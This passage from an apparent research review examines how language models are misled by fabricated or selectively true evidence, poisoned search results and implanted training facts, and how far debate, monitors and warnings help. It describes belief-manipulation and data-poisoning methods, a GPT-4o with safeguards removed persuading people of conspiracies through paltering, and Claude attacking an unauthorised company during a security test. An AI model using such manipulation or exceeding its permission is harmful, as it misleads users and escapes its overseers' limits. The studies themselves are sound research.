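| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-Turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
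| Qwen-Turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

Wan and colleagues report an average increase of 93%, though a percentage is hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1. The ratings themselves show that GPT-5 went from disbelieving the claims to mostly believing them.

GPT-5 did respond to the quality of the evidence, becoming slightly more sceptical when shown the clumsy first drafts. Knowledge also helped it resist false or distorted claims. Revised evidence for plainly false claims raised its rating only to 2.86, below the midpoint, and its ratings for subtle distortions were lower on health (3.21) than on sport (4.08).

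Reasoning made Qwen-Turbo easier to mislead. Wan and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason build on whatever premises they are given and favor a coherent story over their prior knowledge. The result comes from only one model, but it is a reason to doubt that longer reasoning will solve the problem by itself.

When users asked for practical advice, such as whether to get vaccinated, the evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's suggestions, often from cautious to potentially harmful.

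I don't think these results show that the models reasoned badly. Human experts found 89.5% of the evidence credible too. When a model knows little about a recent event and several credible-looking reports support a claim about it, rating the claim higher is reasonable. MISBELIEF has no matching set of true claims with real evidence, so we can't tell whether the models were unusually easy to mislead or were responding as they would to honest reporting. They had no way to check whether the reports existed, because a model that answers only from the text it is given can't trace sources.

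Wan and colleagues propose having another model read the evidence first and add a warning about what its author seems to want readers to believe. With GPT-4.1 writing the warnings, GPT-5's rating for subtle distortions fell from 3.91 to 2.81. But GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, which may have helped it recognize the distortions. Warnings from GPT-5 itself lowered the rating only to 3.37.

A warning on every claim would presumably lower belief in true claims too, but the benchmark can't measure this because it contains only false ones. Wan and colleagues show that GPT-5 almost always recognises that the evidence is meant to support the claim it accompanies, but honest evidence is also meant to support a claim. Looking up the report would give the assistant a much better reason to reject it.

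### True facts that suggest a false conclusion

Checking sources doesn't help when all the sources are accurate. The three sentences about Fukushima would pass any fact-check, because the error is in a connection the reader adds.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested this on 1,090 rumours from six events that people had discussed on Twitter. They used a model to select true material about each event and arrange it into posts that suggested the rumour without stating it. Fourteen models interpreted the posts without seeing the rumour, and afterwards said whether the posts supported it.

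Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. One rumour was that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first victim of the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The posts said that he was there when the attack began and later died. A model concluded with 92% confidence that he had died first, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths. In another case, posts about a siege in a Sydney café mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and a model took 13 to be the number of hostages.

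These models had correct facts but failed to distinguish what they had inferred from what they had read. Two small models accepted more rumours when asked to reason step by step, which is consistent with the result for Qwen-Turbo. Models that reason more can put more effort into connecting the facts without checking whether the connection holds.

A model can make such errors even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Hu and colleagues cite a security test, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude mistook a real company for part of an authorised exercise. The company's name resembled the fictional target's, and its systems were reachable from the exercise network, but neither fact meant that Claude had permission to attack it.

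The researchers combined rumours that the dataset labels false with others it labels unverified. One rumour, that the suspect in the 2014 Ottawa shooting was a convert to Islam, was true. A model that accepted it was right about the suspect, but may still have been wrong to say that the posts established it. The acceptance rates therefore measure belief without sufficient support, rather than belief in falsehoods. The researchers tested none of the leading models of 2026.

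### Why a second opinion may not help

One possible safeguard is to ask several models, or the same model several times, and take a majority vote. Hu and colleagues ran each model five times on each rumour, and majority votes still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models.

Voting works when the voters are usually right and make different mistakes. If five readers each had a 70% chance of accepting a rumour, independently of one another, the majority would accept it 84% of the time. The readers here weren't even independent, because they were runs of the same model reading the same posts, so five of their reports were little better than one, even when they all agreed.

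The researchers also gave the original posts and the five reports to a separate model to judge, and it accepted 58% to 70% of the rumours. The judge was small, with 14 billion parameters, so a stronger model might have done better. But it had enough information to notice that the connection was missing, and the reports presented that connection as a finding. When an assistant reports "13 hostages" without saying that it inferred the number, the mistake is harder for the next reader to catch.

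### Checking for direct support

Hu and colleagues first tried to detect manipulation by finding the posts that most influenced a model. In six models, deleting the most influential post reversed the decision to accept a rumour in 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% for a random post. This influence does not show that the post was misleading, because in invented worlds where the researchers knew every fact, valid evidence produced much the same pattern of influence as misleading evidence.

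They then built a monitor that warns the model when the posts strongly promote a conclusion but no single post, if accurate, would establish it. It would give this warning for our three Fukushima sentences, since none of them says that radiation killed anybody. A statement from UNSCEAR giving a number of radiation deaths would count as direct support, though the monitor wouldn't check whether the statement was genuine.

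The monitor flagged 91.1% of the manipulated sets of posts, compared with 4.4% of ordinary reports in chronological order. In tests on four models, it improved decisions about what to accept by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The smaller gains came from versions with invented names, which the researchers used so that models couldn't rely on memory of the events.

These gains are less impressive than they look. The test included 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and counted any refusal to accept a rumour as correct, so a model that rejected everything would score 66%. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68% and 77% on the versions with invented names, and each scored lower on the versions with real names. Only the monitored models could answer "uncertain", so some of the gain may come from that option alone.

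The monitor also had trouble with true conclusions, finding a directly supporting post for only 39% of them when the researchers arranged the posts as they had for the rumours. Many conclusions need more than one fact. For example, two altitude readings can together show that a plane fell quickly, even if neither does so alone. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the monitor to check each step of such an argument. Until it can do that, it is more useful for flagging claims to recheck than for deciding whether they are true.

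In the Fukushima example, it would be enough for the assistant to check what the prefecture means by "disaster-related" and tell the user that the figure doesn't count deaths from radiation.

### Propaganda in search results

An assistant that looks things up can check sources, but it can also find bad ones. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had, about a third of the time, repeated false claims spread by a Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda.

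A study published that August in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found a much smaller problem. Four chatbots repeated Kremlin-linked disinformation in 5% of their answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%. The study attributed these references mostly to obscure questions that reliable outlets had written little about. Its rates aren't directly comparable with NewsGuard's, because NewsGuard used different questions, including leading ones and requests from users trying to produce propaganda. Both studies are also well over a year old, and chatbots that search the web may have changed since.

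If the second study is right about the cause, search is most dangerous for questions that models have the least information about. An assistant asked about radiation deaths from Fukushima will easily find UNSCEAR, but if it is asked about a small reactor rumour that started yesterday, the only results may be the sites that invented it. In that case the assistant has to find out who published the claim first and whether anybody checked it. If it can't, it should say that it found no reliable report, even if the search returned plenty of pages.

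### False facts learned in training

False information can also end up in a model's weights. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) deliberately taught models false facts to find out whether the models absorbed them like any other fact or only learned to recite them. They tested whether a model used the false fact in related questions, whether it kept asserting it when challenged or asked to examine its own answer, and whether its activations represented the fact as they represent real knowledge.

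Neither stating the false fact in a prompt nor directly editing the weights produced deep belief by these tests, but training on many model-written documents that took the fact for granted often did. False facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were an exception, since they remained fragile and looked different inside the model. Knowledge therefore offers some protection here too, and a model would probably learn a false death toll for a minor accident more easily than it would learn that the Earth is flat.

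Labelling falsehoods in the training data may not stop models from repeating them. Orland reports in *Study finds LLMs persist in treating false claims as true* that researchers trained models on documents containing explicit warnings, either for the whole document or for individual sentences, that certain claims were false. The models still tended to present those claims confidently as true.

If this result holds widely, models treat false claims differently in context and in training. A model can read in its context that Anna believes a red cup is blue, and keep her belief separate from the fact. But training on a text that says "this claim is false" seems to teach the model the claim better than the warning. Articles debunking the Fukushima myth could therefore, in principle, make a model more likely to repeat it, though a real training corpus also contains many texts that state the facts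 correctly.

Training can also give a model preferences that affect which falsehoods it accepts. *Do language models favor their home countries?* audited four models for favouritism towards world leaders and examined how this affected their belief in misinformation. DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly, so a model's country of origin only roughly predicts its preferences.

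A falsehood stored in a model's weights is especially hard for the model to catch, because it may have no record of where the claim came from. If a user asks why it believes the claim, it may cite a plausible source that played no part in how it learned it. If the original article is retracted, the model can't withdraw the claim unless it learns of the retraction. Its best option is to look up the evidence again and compare it with what it remembers, which is also how it would catch an honest mistake.

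## Does reasoning across viewpoints protect against misinformation?

A model resists a falsehood best when it has accurate information about the subject or can check the source. Practice with opposing views might also protect it. An assistant that can state our user's view of nuclear power doesn't have to adopt it. If it can also write a nuclear supporter's best reply, it should identify what the user's evidence leaves out, such as the causes of the deaths counted by Fukushima Prefecture. And if she sees that it has treated her view fairly, she may believe it when it says the radiation claim is false.

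On the other hand, an assistant that can argue any position well can also argue a false one well, and it may be able to predict which reasons the user would find hard to resist. Researchers have tested parts of both arguments, mostly in studies of other questions.

### Arguing for a falsehood without absorbing it

In simple stories, models can distinguish a character's belief about a cup's colour from its real colour. Arguments may be harder to keep separate from a model's own answers, because they give reasons. A model that can write convincing reasons for a wrong answer might later adopt that answer because of them.

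In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 2,052 multiple-choice questions. They told each model to write an argument for a wrong option. In a new session, they asked the same model the question, and if it answered correctly, they showed it the argument, described only as reasoning that supports another choice. No user had disagreed with the model, so it had no user's opinion to defer to. In another version, they added a note saying that the model itself had produced the reasoning in an earlier session. They also pooled the models' longest arguments and, for each question, picked the one that changed the most models' answers.

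| Model | Refused to write the argument | Gave up a right answer | Gave it up when told the argument was its own | Share of the most effective arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.1 | 75.8 | 80.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 11.0 | 64.3 | 83.0 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.3 | 39.3 | 54.3 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.1 | 23.4 | 30.4 | 24.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.6 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 21.5 |
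| Qwen3.5 35B | 13.1 | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.9 |

Every model gave up some right answers when shown arguments it had written on request, and gave up more when the note was added. But the note was misleading because it described the reasoning as the model's response to the same question and left out the instruction to defend a wrong option. Taken at face value, the note was some reason to reconsider, since the model had apparently reached a different answer before.

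Something similar could happen in ordinary use. Suppose the assistant writes our user's letter to the newspaper and stores a copy. A month later, it may find a text in its notes that is labelled as its own work and contains the claim that radiation killed thousands. The label should also show that the assistant wrote the letter at her request, to state her view.

Refusing to argue for falsehoods doesn't seem to protect a model from misinformation. Llama 3.1 8B refused most often and was the easiest to mislead, while GPT-5.1 would argue for almost anything and kept most of its right answers. However, the models wrote their arguments in a separate session, so the experiment can't show whether arguing for a falsehood changes what a model says immediately afterwards. Nikeghbal and colleagues also never gave a model that had the wrong answer a good argument for the right one, so their test can't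 be used to distinguish good judgement from stubbornness.

### Judging between two cases

Writing the best opposing case forces an assistant to look for the other side's evidence. But it might write a good objection and then ignore it, or both cases might leave out the fact that matters.

The closest tests come from research on debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, a model that argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

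In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported an early success for debate. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read, but they could show the judges quotations, which a program checked against the story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views of the pandemic. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology.

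The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after the advice. For Khan and colleagues, the first number comes from judges who had no advice.

| Judges | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (Khan and colleagues) | 60 → 78 | 60 → 88 |
| Models (Khan and colleagues) | 48 → 54 | 48 → 76 |
| People (Rahman and colleagues) | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.2 → 70.1 |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | 51.3 → 48.8 | 41.3 → 57.6 |
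| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | 84.4 → 76.6 | 85.3 → 79.0 |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keep the one most likely to convince a judge. This made judges more accurate in debates, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. But judges who heard from a single adviser became less accurate.

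In the COVID-19 study, debate helped mainly by making people less likely to abandon correct answers. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges were also more accurate after debates than after hearing one adviser (69.0% against 64.3%), but that difference could be due to chance.

The comparison favors debate, though, because few people would keep using an adviser that was wrong half of the time. Judging from Rahman and colleagues' session counts, people reached the right answer about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates held, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would leave people more accurate than the debates did. Debate is most useful when the adviser may be unreliable or dishonest.

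The human result in Carro and colleagues' study is also weaker than it looks. By design, about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, and judges in the debate condition started at 41.3% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%, and that rise is more than half of the gain the study found.

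Debate helped some model judges and harmed others. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 also dropped, but this could be due to chance. In another version, Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. After the debate, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one.

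That could just be good role play, since someone with the false belief might well judge the debate that way. But an assistant that weighs evidence from inside an assigned viewpoint will repeat that viewpoint's mistakes unless it returns to its own assessment before saying what is true.

### Both sides from the same model

Debate seems to work best when it gives the judge new information. Carro and colleagues report that earlier studies found no consistent advantage over judges answering directly when the debaters knew nothing the judge didn't. A model that writes both cases itself gets no new information either. Writing the supporter's reply may still remind it of something it knows but failed to think of, such as what "disaster-related" means in the Fukushima count, but it won't help much with a reactor rumour that started yesterday.

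The two cases may also contain the same mistakes. A majority vote among runs of one model can preserve an error they share, and discussion between copies can make the answers worse. Carro and colleagues let panels of judges discuss each debate before giving a final answer. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven drawn from five models, with varied personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so judges in the minority were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. One assistant imagining several viewpoints is probably more like the panel of copies.

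Another approach is to tell a model to be open-minded. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, gave models a "belief box", a list in the prompt of statements to treat as their beliefs, each with a strength from 1 to 5. They represent the effect of an argument on a belief as

$$v' = v + \lambda a$$

where $v$ and $v'$ are the strengths before and after, $a$ is the pull of the argument, and $\lambda$ is the model's open-mindedness, from 0 to 1. If a belief has strength 4 and an argument pulls it down by 2, a model with $\lambda = 0.5$ ends at 3.

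However, $\lambda$ multiplies good and bad arguments alike. Bilgin and colleagues tested three older models on 46 ethics cases in which one side had won a human debate. Instructions to be more open-minded made the models switch sides more often, both toward the winning side and away from it. This is the familiar trade-off between resisting errors and accepting corrections.

### Believing a correction

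An assistant that gets the facts right still can't correct people who don't believe it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how much less persuasive a reputation for bias makes an assistant. They had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to persuade participants of the view most economists share, without saying anything false.

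Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Others also read about political donations or statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a photo of him beside a politician from that party. Another group read only that AI systems can be biased, with no direction given, and the rest read nothing.

Without any warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the warning about training data and by 0.86 after the version with Altman, the strongest warning, which cut the correction by 28%. The general warning had no significant effect. About 34% of participants who saw no warning gave up the misconception completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest one. Participants who saw the strongest warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more.

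Some of the six misconceptions are not purely factual. For example, the claim that the government should cut spending in hard times as a household does is partly a judgement about policy. More importantly, DiGiuseppe and Robison changed the model's reputation without changing how it treated anyone's views. They show that seeming partisan weakens corrections, but not that our user would believe an assistant more if it first stated her view well. A condition testing this would be easy to add.

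Trust can also make a false correction more convincing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an assistant. Depending on the condition, the assistant argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant that was right on all four 67% of the time and the one that was wrong on all four 21% of the time. But after arguing for four right answers, the assistant could still talk people into a wrong one.

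Without that feedback, people followed the always-right assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time, and the researchers conclude that the two were equally persuasive. People therefore learned which assistant to trust only because they were told the answers. Our user usually won't be told, particularly on a subject she has never studied. Flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion, so she may think an assistant is fair just because it is pleasant.

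### Persuading people for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested how well one model could argue either side. Each of 2,724 Americans chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, on a topic such as the Kennedy assassination, COVID-19 or rigged elections. They rated how likely the theory was to be true from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who started between 25 and 75. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory in a conversation in which the participant could send up to ten messages.

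The researchers ran the experiment three times: with a version of GPT-4o whose safety training they had largely undone, with the standard version, and with the standard version instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

| GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
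| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was on average about as good at promoting a conspiracy theory as at debunking it, and OpenAI's safeguards made no significant difference. With the safeguards removed, however, large changes in belief were more common after debunking, which shifted the beliefs of 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 8% for promotion. People who had heard one conspiracy theory defended also became more inclined to believe others.

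People said the conspiracy-promoting AI gave them more new information than the debunking one (6.15 against 5.14 on a ten-point scale), made better arguments (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and was more collaborative. Their trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after talking to it, compared with 0.37 after debunking. They rated the two as about equally unbiased. A reputation for fairness therefore doesn't give honest assistants an advantage if people can't tell which assistants deserve it.

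After the conversations promoting the belief, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second chatbot corrected the false claims. This lowered belief to 5.8 points below its starting level in the first experiment and 3.2 points below in the second. That is encouraging, but the correction came immediately, from a chatbot with access to what the first one had said. Someone misled outside an experiment might be corrected months later or not at all.

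Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it much less effective at promoting the theory and about as effective at debunking it as before. In roughly 15% of the conversations meant to promote the theory, the model didn't do so. It often started to argue for the theory, then argued against it as it laid out the facts. Participants in these conversations ended up believing the theory 14.4 points less.

These reversals account for much of the improvement. If they are left out, the averages imply that promotion still raised belief by about 8 points, or two-thirds of its effect without the instruction. (Costello and colleagues report a 67% reduction in these conversations, but their other figures fit 67% remaining.)

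GPT-4o could do this while telling the truth. An automated fact-checker rated its claims at about 90 out of 100 in both conditions of the last experiment. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and the three accurate sentences about Fukushima would be an example. Telling the model to avoid false claims doesn't prevent paltering, so a developer would also have to tell it not to create a false impression.

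The experiments leave little doubt that a model can use its skill at arguing either side to mislead people, although GPT-4o is an old model and each person had only one conversation with it. They are much weaker evidence that representing viewpoints faithfully makes a model more dangerous. GPT-4o only had to persuade undecided people, not speak as a believer would. And in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, writing as a partisan did not make GPT-4 reliably more persuasive.

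### A standard for acceptable influence

An assistant can also change someone's mind for good reasons. If our user worries less about nuclear waste after learning how engineers store it, nobody has misled her. But an evaluator can't check her new opinion against the facts when the question is one of values.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the standard instead. In these polls, a random sample of citizens gives opinions on policies, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts, then gives opinions again. People who disagree about nuclear power might still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind.

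The researchers had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed one of 12 policy topics, which together covered 65 proposals from earlier polls, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations tended to raise support for proposals where deliberation had also raised it. The travel conversations showed no such pattern, so the match came from discussing the topic, not just from using a chatbot. The six models had similar effects, although people enjoyed some much more than others.

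The conversations matched the deliberative polls only in average opinion. Deliberation narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the conversations left it almost unchanged. Opinions also spread out slightly after the conversations but moved closer together in the polls. Participants in a deliberative poll have to listen to people who disagree with them. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this.

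Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match the polls. A model could reach the same average by manipulating people, and it might sometimes inform them better than the poll did. The experts who prepare a poll's reading material also have to decide what counts as balanced. Comparing a model with the polls is most useful for spotting suspicious differences, such as when a model moves people towards policies that benefit its developer. It is the wrong test for factual questions such as whether radiation killed thousands, because the number of deaths doesn't depend on what people conclude after deliberating.

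### Warning users

A warning relies on users to protect themselves. In September 2026, Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reported two trials with 3,208 Americans in total.

In one study, GPT-4.1 argued with people about housing policy, and in the other, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can sound confident and may present only one side, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

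The warning cut the change in people's opinions by about half (48%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would take made no significant further difference, and people's general trust in AI didn't fall significantly. The percentage is less certain than it sounds, because the models mostly argued against people's first answers, and some people with strong opinions would have given milder answers the second time anyway.

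Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning also weakens accurate corrections. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning about bias didn't weaken corrections, which is encouraging, but it was worded differently and didn't mention manipulation. A better trial would give the same warning before honest and misleading conversations on the same topic.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to measure both how faithfully models state opposing views and how well they resist misinformation, while controlling for general ability. Without that control, a strong model might do well on both tests simply because it knows more and reasons better.

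*Who Flips?* comes closest to answering this question. The models that were hardest to mislead also tended to write the most effective arguments for wrong answers, which fits the idea that knowing the other side's case protects a model. But general ability could explain both results. Among the three Qwen models, the larger ones kept more of their correct answers, yet the 9-billion-parameter model wrote fewer of the most effective arguments than the 4-billion-parameter model. An argument that fools other models may also be nothing like what people who hold the view would say.

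Contrary to Nikeghbal and colleagues, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) found that the models hardest to persuade were among the least persuasive. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) ranked models by their scores on a mathematics benchmark and found that weaker models were easier to persuade, but that ability had less effect on how well they persuaded others. Letting models reason before answering generally made them more resistant to persuasion. A comparison of existing models would therefore have to account for both ability and reasoning, which is hard to do with only seven or so models.

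A better study would train two copies of the same model. One copy would practise stating opposing views, and people who hold each view would mark its statements. The other would get the same amount of practice summarising neutral articles on the same topics. The researchers would check that both copies still knew the same facts and reasoned equally well. They would then give both copies unsupported false claims, invented studies and misleading selections of true facts, mixed with good evidence that ought to change their answers.

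If practice with viewpoints protects a model, the copy that had this practice should reject more of the misleading material than the other copy and accept just as much of the good evidence. The researchers could then test whether the practice also made that copy better at misleading people, by having both copies try to persuade volunteers of false claims and correcting those claims afterwards.
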